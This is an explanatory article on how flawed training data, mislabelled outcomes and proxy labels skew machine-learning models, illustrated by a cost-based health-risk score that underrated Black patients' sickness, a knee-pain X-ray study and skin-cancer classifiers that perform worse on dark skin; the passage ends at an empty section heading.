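# How flawed training data limits AI systems, in medicine and other high-stakes uses

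## How a trained model takes on the faults of its data

Machine learning is a way of building software in which the programmer supplies recorded examples instead of writing out rules. A training procedure then adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit the examples. Hospitals use such models to read scans and estimate who will fall ill, police forces to forecast crime, employers to sort applications, and welfare offices to select claims for checking. Developers train chatbots with the same kind of procedure on a far larger scale.

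The examples, or training data, come from the patients who reached a clinic, the tests a doctor chose to order, or the arrests an officer made. A model fitted to them reproduces their patterns, including the absence of people who never reached the clinic, the errors in what staff wrote down, and the way earlier decision-makers treated people. All of these problems are commonly called "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, objected that the phrase covers too many separate problems to help anyone fix them, since a remedy for one can leave another in place. Telling the problems apart takes a little arithmetic, starting with the number that training lowers.

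### Training lowers an average

A model that estimates whether a patient has a disease is trained on examples. Each example consists of inputs x (age, blood tests, perhaps an image) and a label y, the recorded answer (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). The model is a formula that turns x into an output between 0 and 1, and its parameters are the formula's adjustable numbers. A simple risk score may have a dozen parameters, and a large language model may have many billions.

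A loss function scores each output against the label. With squared error, an output of 0.8 for a patient with the label "ill" costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the same output for a patient with the label "healthy" costs 0.64. Training computes the loss on the examples, works out which small change in each parameter would lower it, makes the change, and repeats. The quantity that falls is the average over all n examples. Statisticians call the method empirical risk minimisation, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives its objective in the usual form:

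L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + ℓ(x₂, y₂; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The formula has no term for groups of people, yet it weights them. Gather the examples from group A and those from group B, and the same average becomes

L(θ) = α_A × L_A(θ) + α_B × L_B(θ)

where L_A is the average loss within group A and α_A is that group's share of the data. If A supplies 90% of the examples, a change that lowers A's average loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.08 still lowers the total, and training keeps it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the outcome representation disparity: a low loss overall and a high one in a small group. The weighting does no damage where one setting of the parameters suits everybody. It matters when the groups need different settings.

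### One cut-off for two groups

An invented example shows the trade-off in numbers. A blood test gives a value x from 0 to 10, with every value equally common in each of two groups. People in group A, who make up 90% of the data, are ill when x is above 5. People in group B, the other 10%, are ill when x is above 3. The model has one parameter, a cut-off t, and labels everyone with x above t "ill". Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

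For any t between 3 and 5, the model wrongly calls ill the members of A who lie between t and 5, and wrongly calls healthy the members of B who lie between 3 and t. The average error is

0.9 × (5 − t)/10 + 0.1 × (t − 3)/10 = 0.42 − 0.08t

which falls all the way to t = 5 and rises again beyond it. At 5 the model is right about 98% of people. It makes no mistakes in A. In B it misses everyone between 3 and 5, which is 2 in 7 of the group's ill members. Ten times as many examples in the same proportions would leave the cut-off exactly where it is.

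The best cut-off depends on how much weight each group gets. If the two groups count equally, the average error is 10% at every cut-off from 3 to 5, because whatever one group gains the other loses. If B made up more than half of the data, the best cut-off would jump to 3 and all the mistakes would fall on A. Another option is to minimise the error of whichever group fares worse, an objective that *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) sets out in general form. Here it gives t = 4, with a 10% error in each group. Overall accuracy drops from 98% to 90%, and a tenth of group A, all of them healthy, now hear that they are ill. Whether this is an improvement depends on someone's judgement of how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

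Only a model that can tell the groups apart can avoid both errors, by using a cut-off of 5 for A and 3 for B. Suresh and Guttag give a real example in HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model for diabetic complications may not be the best for any group, even if all groups are equally common in the data.

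With separate cut-offs, the number of examples matters again, because B's cut-off must be set from B's examples alone. These lie nine times as far apart along the scale as A's, so they determine the cut-off far less precisely. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) class this kind of error as variance, the part that depends on which examples happened to be in the sample, and note that unequal sample sizes can make it differ between groups. Adding examples from B does reduce this error.

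Each group's share of the training data also changes if people stop using a system that serves them badly. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service with two groups of users that began equal in size, with similarly high accuracy for both, and had users leave in proportion to the errors they encountered. Chance fluctuations made one group larger, retraining favoured that group, and after 500 rounds hardly anyone from the other group was left.

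### What the objective leaves out

An AI system has no built-in ethical concern during training, in the sense that a harm affects its parameters only if it changes the training objective. The objective is the number that training lowers (a loss) or, in systems that learn from scores for their outputs or actions, raises (a reward). It contains only what someone wrote into it. In the example above, the missed illnesses in group B count in the average as wrong answers on 2% of people, and they would count the same if they were scattered evenly over everyone. The objective does not include what happens to those patients afterwards.

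Baumann (2025) writes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that developers typically optimise for accuracy and efficiency, and that the resulting decision systems are "not fair by default". Training does respond to a concern once it is part of the objective. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, describe a study of 56 algorithms that detect irregular heart rhythms from electrocardiograms. It found a 39% difference in accuracy between Black and Asian patients despite similar overall figures. When the researchers, Alday and colleagues, retrained their own model with an added constraint, the differences by race, sex and age shrank, though overall performance fell modestly.

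Whether a trained model can acquire something like ethical concern from its examples or rewards is a separate, open question. The question is pressing for chatbots that companies train on users' approval.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of right answers, concealed the trouble in group B. Medical studies usually report other measures, each with its own blind spot.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects. With the cut-off at 5, sensitivity is 100% in group A and about 71% (5 in 7) in group B.

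AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks cases. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain it as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If x is used as the score in the invented example, the AUC is exactly 1 within each group, because every ill member has a higher value than every healthy one. For the two groups together, it is still above 0.99. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a model with a nearly perfect AUC can still miss 2 in 7 of one group's ill members.

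Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates among people with the same score. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of an illness, about 20% of them turn out to have it. A common summary is the ratio of observed to expected cases, where a value above 1 means the model underestimates the risk.

In ordinary use all of these compare the model's output with recorded labels. If the labels are wrong, so is the comparison.

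### Wrong labels

Training fits a model to the recorded labels, including the faulty ones. If a share p of patients with identical inputs are labeled "ill", a model that outputs q for all of them has an average squared loss of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches the recorded rate of illness, even if the true rate is different.

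Suppose first that clerical slips flip every label with the same probability ρ, below one half, no matter whose it is. This is label noise. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give the result:

recorded rate = (1 − 2ρ) × true risk + ρ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives (recorded rate − ½) = (1 − 2ρ) × (true risk − ½). A patient who is more likely ill than healthy still has a recorded rate above one half, so the best yes-or-no rule does not change. But the percentages shift toward 50%, which spoils the calibration. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a true risk of 90% appears as 74% and a true risk of 10% appears as 26%.

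Learning a good rule from partly mislabelled data takes more examples. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves that a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is enough, where ρ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is nearly three times as many as with correct labels when a fifth are wrong, and 25 times as many when two fifths are. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and accuracy stayed above 90%. This is possible because, with ten possible answers, the right one can remain the most common label even when nearly nine in ten labels are wrong. The networks still needed more correctly labelled images as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed 2,000 when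 there were ten randomly labelled images for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

This reassurance applies only to models flexible enough to express the best rule. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a case constructed by Long and Servedio in which random label flips, however rare, make standard linear methods no better than guessing.

Errors that run in one direction bias a model's predictions, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose doctors record illness in group B only 60% of the time, missing cases at random, and never record it in healthy people. For a patient in B with true risk p, the recorded rate is 0.6 × p, and a model that can identify members of B gets closer to that figure as the data grows. At the usual cut-off of one half, a member of B needs a true risk above 83% before the model classifies them as ill.

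The model still ranks patients within group B correctly by risk. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) shows that this holds for any constant recording rate. But the model can misrank patients from different groups. A patient in B with a true risk of 50% scores 0.3, and so ranks below a patient in A with a true risk of 40%, who scores 0.4 because A's records are complete. A test against the same records would not detect this error, because they show illness in 30% of the B patients who score 0.3.

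Dividing B's scores by 0.6 would correct them, but 0.6, the share of cases recorded, cannot be determined from the data. A recorded rate of 6% could mean that 10% of the group has the disease and four in ten cases go unrecorded, or that 6% has it and every case is recorded. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, a low prevalence cannot be distinguished from a low recording rate.

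Outside information can show whether a group has less disease or is just tested less. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) used records of who was tested and how advanced the disease was at diagnosis. They reasoned that a group diagnosed late was probably tested too little. In their simulations, the correction lowered the ratio of observed to expected cases in the under-diagnosed group from 1.34 to 1.02. The method assumes that the disease only gets worse and, in its basic form, that tests are never wrong, but it still beat the uncorrected model when the simulations broke some of its assumptions.

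### Illness that nobody recorded

Datasets rarely record a random 60% of illnesses. More often, whether an illness is recorded depends on someone's decision. Many medical datasets count a patient without a test result as healthy, so the label depends on whether the doctor ordered the test as well as on the disease.

Chang and colleagues worked out when undertesting creates a gap in a model's performance between groups. If two groups have the same inputs and the same risks, the model cannot distinguish them and performs the same on both. In simulations where one group had a higher risk, undertesting that group opened a gap in AUC that widened as more cases went unrecorded. Undertesting the lower-risk group left the gap at 0.01 or less. They also examined MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of American hospital records, and found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive several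 common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This does not prove that Black patients were undertested, since the patients' needs may have differed.

Measuring what medical records leave out requires testing people whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. UK Biobank, a study of about half a million volunteers, took blood from its participants at enrolment. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those with blood values in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range.

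The researchers then trained models on identical inputs, some with recorded diagnoses as labels and others with the blood results, and used each to choose which tenth of the people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than those trained on blood results. The anaemia models also ranked differently depending on the measure used to evaluate them. The one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia at enrolment.

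Anaemia was recorded within five years more often among the most deprived participants than among the least deprived (by 11 percentage points), and more often among non-white than white participants (by 14 points), though one might expect the opposite. Severity did not explain the difference. For diabetes, switching to blood results raised the share of unrecorded non-white cases that the model found from 32% to 89%. To find them, the model selected 74% of the non-white group for testing, up from 26%, and only about 3% of those selected had a value in the diabetes range.

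Doctors may have had good reason to leave some borderline values uncoded, since a single blood result is not a diagnosis. But this cannot explain the whole shortfall, which grew when Jeong and colleagues counted only clearer cases, reaching 48% for more marked anaemia.

### Six faults

The faults differ in what has gone wrong and in whether more data of the same kind would help.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Would more of the same data help? |
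|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | A group or condition has too few examples for the model to learn its patterns | Yes, if enough of it comes from that group |
| Measurement error | The inputs differ from the quantities they stand for | No |
| Label noise | Labels are wrong at random, with no tendency against any group | Yes |
| Label bias | Labels are wrong in a consistent direction for some group or kind of case | No |
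| Historical bias | The records are accurate, but the world they describe treated some people worse | No |
| Selective recording | Outcomes are on record only for people whom an earlier decision singled out | No |

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the last column with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. The other has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it rarely favours women. Adding more examples of women doesn't help him, because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. The ratings are proxy labels, which are recorded quantities used in place of the one that matters, as the cost of a patient's care can be used in place of how sick the patient is.

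Unlike the other kinds of bias, historical bias cannot be detected by checking against the facts. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that showed women 5% of the time would have matched the actual share. Whether it should match is a judgement about what the search is for.

Measurement error can hurt one group more than another even when the instrument is equally imprecise for everyone. If a reading is unreliable, the best prediction leans towards what is typical of the whole population, so it errs most for people whose true values are far from typical. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses this effect in linear models and concludes that neither more data nor a separate model for each group removes the gap. Some instruments are also less accurate for particular groups. Kulkarni and Visweswaran give the example of pulse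 oximeters, fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen and whose accuracy varies with skin tone. They add that when patients with darker skin are also scarce in the training data, a model may pass on or enlarge the sensor's error, which a better sample might have exposed.

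## A health-risk score that used cost to stand for sickness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software that ranks patients by how much help they are likely to need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

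In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care as a proxy label for sickness, but that cost was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients.

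Outside researchers can seldom trace a fault in a commercial model to its source, because companies keep the training data and the objective private. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, had the health-risk model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the later health records of the people it scored.

### Same score, different health

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a gap between insured and uninsured people cannot explain the results.

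The model's inputs were each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, taken from a year of insurance claims. The developer excluded race. The model forecast each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital used the forecast as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For each patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to the primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

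To check the scores against health, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, hypertension or kidney failure. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a marker of diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical studies, the researchers estimated that these gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

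A simpler audit that compared only selection rates or average scores could easily have missed the score's bias against Black patients. They made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the patients whom the hospital selected automatically, so the tool would have appeared to favour them. Their average score was also slightly higher than that of white patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). But they had an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and the small difference in scores did not reflect how much sicker they were.

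### What equal treatment of equal illness would change

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the flawed score had affected which patients were automatically selected. They compared a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this with the next pair until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

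The simulation equalises health at the margin without fixing each group's share of the places. A rule that fixed the shares directly would face a serious objection. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, use lung cancer screening to show that equal selection rates can harm every group when the groups differ in risk. Black people at fairly high risk would miss a scan, while Asian and Hispanic people at low risk would have one they did not need. Coots and colleagues still treat the cost score as a genuine case of bias, because the model was predicting the wrong thing.

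The 46.5% figure does not show what a better model would achieve, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model must predict a year ahead, and counted every condition as equally serious. When the researchers trained their own model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group.

### Why an accurate cost forecast was biased

The score was well calibrated to cost, the label it was trained to predict, for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Anyone who tested the model's cost predictions would have found little wrong.

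The gap arose because Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower costs for hospital surgery and specialist visits, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

A hypothetical example shows how an accurate cost forecast can fail to rank patients by sickness. Suppose that care costs $2,000 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, who receive less of it. Care then costs $8,000 a year for both a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. A perfect cost forecast gives them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

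Leaving race out prevents this only if no other input distinguishes the groups. Suppose a model's only input is the number of conditions, and one patient in ten is Black. If patients with four conditions cost $8,000 when white and $6,400 when Black, the model predicts the average for all of them, 0.9 × $8,000 + 0.1 × $6,400 = $7,840, so equally ill patients get equal scores. If last year's spending is added as an input and each patient's spending stays the same, the model can predict $8,000 and $6,400 exactly, but the Black patient then ranks below an equally ill white one. The real model's inputs included detailed costs.

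The usual remedies for under-representation would therefore not have helped and could have done harm. More records of Black patients, for example, would have made the model better at predicting their lower costs. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) makes a similar point about training a separate model for each group, which can improve predictions of a biased proxy and thereby introduce unfairness in the outcome the proxy stands for.

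Their paper also gives a criterion for when a proxy of this kind is safe. Write H for a patient's true health, A for the group and C for the proxy, here cost. If C is a consequence of H, the proxy counts as unbiased when

C ⊥ A | H

which means that among people in equal health, cost does not depend on group. The $1,801 difference suggests that cost fails. The difficulty is that H itself is rarely on record, so a researcher needs a second proxy to expose the first. If the second one meets the criterion, a gap in it between patients with equal scores implies a gap in true health. Finding no gap proves less, since a noisy proxy can hide one.

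The 2019 study used chronic conditions as its second proxy for sickness, but the records list only diagnosed conditions. Black patients used less care, so they plausibly had more undiagnosed illness, and if they did, the true gap was wider than 26%. The true gap could also be narrower, because anaemia was recorded more often among non-white participants in the British data that Jeong and colleagues analysed. The laboratory results strengthen the finding because they measure severity directly, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

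### Why equally ill patients cost less

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to identify poverty as part of the explanation. Even patients with insurance may lack transport to a clinic or time away from work and children, and these obstacles affect Black patients more to the extent that they are poorer.

Interactions between patients and doctors may also contribute to the difference in spending. In a trial in Oakland, California, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted noticeably more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also trust the health system less on average. Some studies trace this to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for instance in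 how much pain they can tolerate. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributes to the $1,801 difference, but a model trained on cost learns the whole difference regardless of its causes.

### The case for cost

Cost was a reasonable label. The programme exists partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Insurers already hold detailed records of spending, whereas health has no single accepted measure. Predicting cost was also the norm. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten widely used risk tools in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

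Obermeyer and colleagues answer that total cost is a poor guide even to savings. Care management raises spending on primary care and help at home, but saves money by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital. A health system that wants to save money should therefore predict the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. One that wants to manage chronic illness better could predict the illnesses themselves.

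None of these labels measures the programme's causal effect on a patient, which is the difference between the patient's health with the extra care and without it. Health systems instead assume that the neediest patients benefit most. That assumption may fail for someone too ill for extra appointments to help, and a better measure of sickness would not solve this problem.

### Three labels on the same patients

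The researchers then examined how much the choice of label matters. They trained three models in the same way on a random two thirds of their data, without race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores and gives their share of the test group's total for each outcome.

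| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly in how well they find costs and illness, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The avoidable-cost column is the most relevant to the financial argument. If the programme saves money by preventing emergencies, the model trained on total cost is not the best choice, even for a buyer with no interest in fairness. The model trained on avoidable cost finds more of the preventable spending and more of the illness, and it selects about 50% more Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions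 finds only half a percentage point less of the avoidable cost than the model trained on total cost.

### Doctors who could overrule the score

Doctors at the hospital reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile, so enrolment did not depend entirely on the score. They could see patients' medical records and could have noticed that some were sicker than their scores indicated.

Of the sample, 1.3% enrolled in the programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. For comparison, the researchers drew patients at random from each band of scores, in the same numbers as the programme had enrolled from that band, and got a group that was 18.3% Black. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health regardless of cost score would have given 29.2%.

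Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the effect, because the paper reports a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, which chance could easily produce. Enrolment also did not favour the sicker patients within a band. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for those drawn at random and 6.4% for those chosen by predicted health. Doctors were not solely responsible for these results, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, and the simulations could not account for all of them.

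### Changing the label

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same fault. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried a repair. They kept the patients, the inputs and the training procedure, with race still excluded, and replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and of health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. (A summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked at the time, gives 86%, but the two counts work out to 84%.)

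The researchers stress that this took no new statistical technique. A constraint like the one Alday and colleagues added to their heart-rhythm model would have helped little if it had equalised errors in predicted cost, because those errors were already nearly equal. Someone had to notice that the label was the wrong quantity and find a better label in the records.

The 84% figure measures agreement between scores and records, not whether any patient received better care. The paper presents the new index as a first step towards a model that the manufacturer might release later. The index also leaves out any illness that doctors failed to diagnose.

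Other medical scores have had similar problems. Coots and colleagues describe the Framingham Risk Score, which predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, a condition more common among Black Americans. The score could rank coronary risk well and still understate Black Americans' overall risk of heart disease. The newer PREVENT equations include heart failure. In lung cancer screening, some models predict how many years of life a scan would add. Critics worry that these models give Black patients lower priority because their life expectancy is shorter, for reasons such as income and where they live. Outside medicine, using arrests to stand for crime raises the same problem.

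### Training on patients' pain

Obermeyer and his co-author, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, later worked with the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and others on a case in which the questionable label was a medical judgement. Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black and lower-income patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so some researchers suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress. The grade might instead have missed something in the knee itself. According to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), the scale dates from the 1950s and is based on a population that was not very diverse.

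A neural network trained to reproduce the grade would have had the same omissions. The team instead trained theirs to predict pain from the X-ray, using the score patients gave each knee on a standard questionnaire. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the training data came from 2,877 people and the test data from another 1,295, and that the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

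The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's score accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval, 3.2 to 11.8). The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. Networks trained without Black, lower-income or less-educated patients did worse than networks trained on equally large but more varied samples.

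More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, so the figures support a weaker claim than Leskovec's statement to Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee". The results also show only that some pattern in the image is associated with pain, not that the pattern causes it. Still, the network used only the X-ray, so the images must contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. Doctors consider the grade when deciding who should have a knee replacement, and a grade that misses part of the damage could keep some patients from surgery. The researchers did not test whether surgeons would decide differently with the new score.

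Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because people use pain scales differently. Its advantage over cost is that it comes from the patient and does not depend on how much treatment they have had.

### Whether the industry has changed

Evidence of change since 2019 is limited. KFF, an American health policy organisation, interviewed Obermeyer in June 2026 about the industry's progress since his study. The introduction to the interview, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), credits his research with influencing hospitals' use of AI worldwide, but it gives no count of the tools that changed.

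In a 2025 review, Coots and colleagues still call selecting patients by predicted expense "a common strategy". They cite the 2019 study itself for this, so the remark is weak evidence about current practice. They think choosing the target carefully can fix and prevent label bias "at least in some circumstances".

The financial pressures that made cost an attractive measure remain. In another interview from June 2026, KFF's *AI* (2026), Toyin Ajayi said roughly 60% of health care AI investment goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment. Ajayi runs Cityblock Health, which provides care to people on low incomes, and so has a stake in the argument. The figure also doesn't show which label a hospital uses to choose patients for extra care.

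Change is easier to document in formulas that use race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from them. The best-known example estimates kidney function from a blood test and used to adjust the result upwards for Black patients. Coots and colleagues argue that the adjusted estimates were largely accurate, and that simply dropping the adjustment made Black patients look sicker than they probably were. A later equation replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C. A hospital could make all these changes and still choose patients for extra care by predicted cost, because race was never an input to the cost score.

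## Skin-disease classifiers trained mostly on light skin and on cancer

The cost score's training data included plenty of Black patients, but its label was flawed. Classifiers that diagnose skin disease from pictures have a more basic problem, because the archives they learn from contain few pictures of dark skin and few of everyday complaints such as eczema and fungal infection. Either gap could cause a classifier to misdiagnose a dark-skinned patient with eczema, and closing each gap requires different pictures.

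### What the archives contain

The best-known public archives hold dermatoscope pictures of growths that might be cancer. A dermatoscope is a lighted magnifier that doctors use to examine skin. HAM10000, which many developers use for training, has 10,015 of these pictures. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, found 21 open datasets with a total of 106,950 images and concluded that the datasets substantially under-represent darker skin. Only 2.1% of the images came with the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The type describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and is a rough guide to its colour. The missing records are also a problem because nobody can measure a classifier's accuracy on dark skin with pictures of unknown skin type.

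A 2026 review of reviews, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway*, counted 35 public datasets, three of which had skin-tone labels. The diagnoses were mostly melanoma and common harmless growths such as moles. Rare cancers and inflammatory conditions such as eczema were scarce.

### A test with 656 biopsied lesions

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a test set, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), to measure the effect of skin tone. They searched Stanford's clinic records from 2010 to 2020 for lesions that doctors had both photographed and biopsied, so that a laboratory had confirmed every diagnosis. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for one with the same diagnosis on light skin (types I and II), in a patient of the same sex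 and similar age. Of the 656 photographs in DDI, 207 show dark skin (48 cancers), 208 show light skin (49 cancers), and the rest show types III and IV.

The researchers tested three classifiers that label a lesion as cancerous or not. ModelDerm is an online service trained on data from white and Asian patients. The researchers trained the other two themselves, following published methods and using data from mostly white patients. They trained DeepDerm on five sources and the other on HAM10000 alone. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and their sensitivity in the table is based on their majority vote.

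| | AUC on its own test images | AUC, all of DDI | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| HAM10000 classifier | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

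All three classifiers had a lower AUC on dark skin than on light skin, but the drop from their own test images to the light-skin images in DDI was larger. DeepDerm's AUC fell from 0.88 on its own test images to 0.61 on light skin and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, on dark skin. Part of the first drop arose because DDI consists of biopsied lesions. Doctors biopsy only lesions that worry them, so the harmless lesions in DDI look more like cancer than those in an ordinary test. DDI also includes diseases that were rare or absent in training, and the HAM10000 classifier was trained without ordinary photographs.

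The sensitivity figures also depend on a cut-off. Daneshjou and colleagues kept the cut-offs chosen on each classifier's original test images, to mimic a commercial product. ModelDerm found 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin, and DeepDerm found 34 and 11. Both also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. DeepDerm wrongly flagged 62% of the harmless lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin, so it flagged lesions on light skin more often whether or not they were cancerous. A lower cut-off for dark skin would have caught more cancers, but no cut-off can make a classifier with an AUC of 0.50 separate cancers from harmless lesions better than chance. The HAM10000 classifier's cut-off suited the new photographs so badly that the classifier labelled nearly every lesion harmless.

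### Rare cancers among the dark-skin photographs

The researchers matched the photographs of light and dark skin imperfectly. When they could not find the same diagnosis on light skin, they accepted a related one, which kept the number of cancers nearly equal but let the types differ. They classed 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as uncommon types, which include Kaposi sarcoma and lymphomas of the skin, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. A classifier that had learned to recognise only common cancers would do worse on the dark-skin photographs even if skin colour did not affect its accuracy.

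Leaving out uncommon diseases makes the comparison fairer. ModelDerm's AUC is then about the same on light skin (0.68) and dark skin (0.70), while DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the HAM10000 classifier (0.75 and 0.62) still do worse on dark skin. This is consistent with the greater variety of skin tones in ModelDerm's training data. But the comparison includes only 16 cancers on dark skin, and the 95% confidence interval for ModelDerm's AUC on dark skin runs from 0.57 to 0.82.

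The December 2025 meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an average AUC gap of 0.07 across studies, smaller than the gap of 0.09 to 0.15 on the full DDI set.

### Changing the training or adding images

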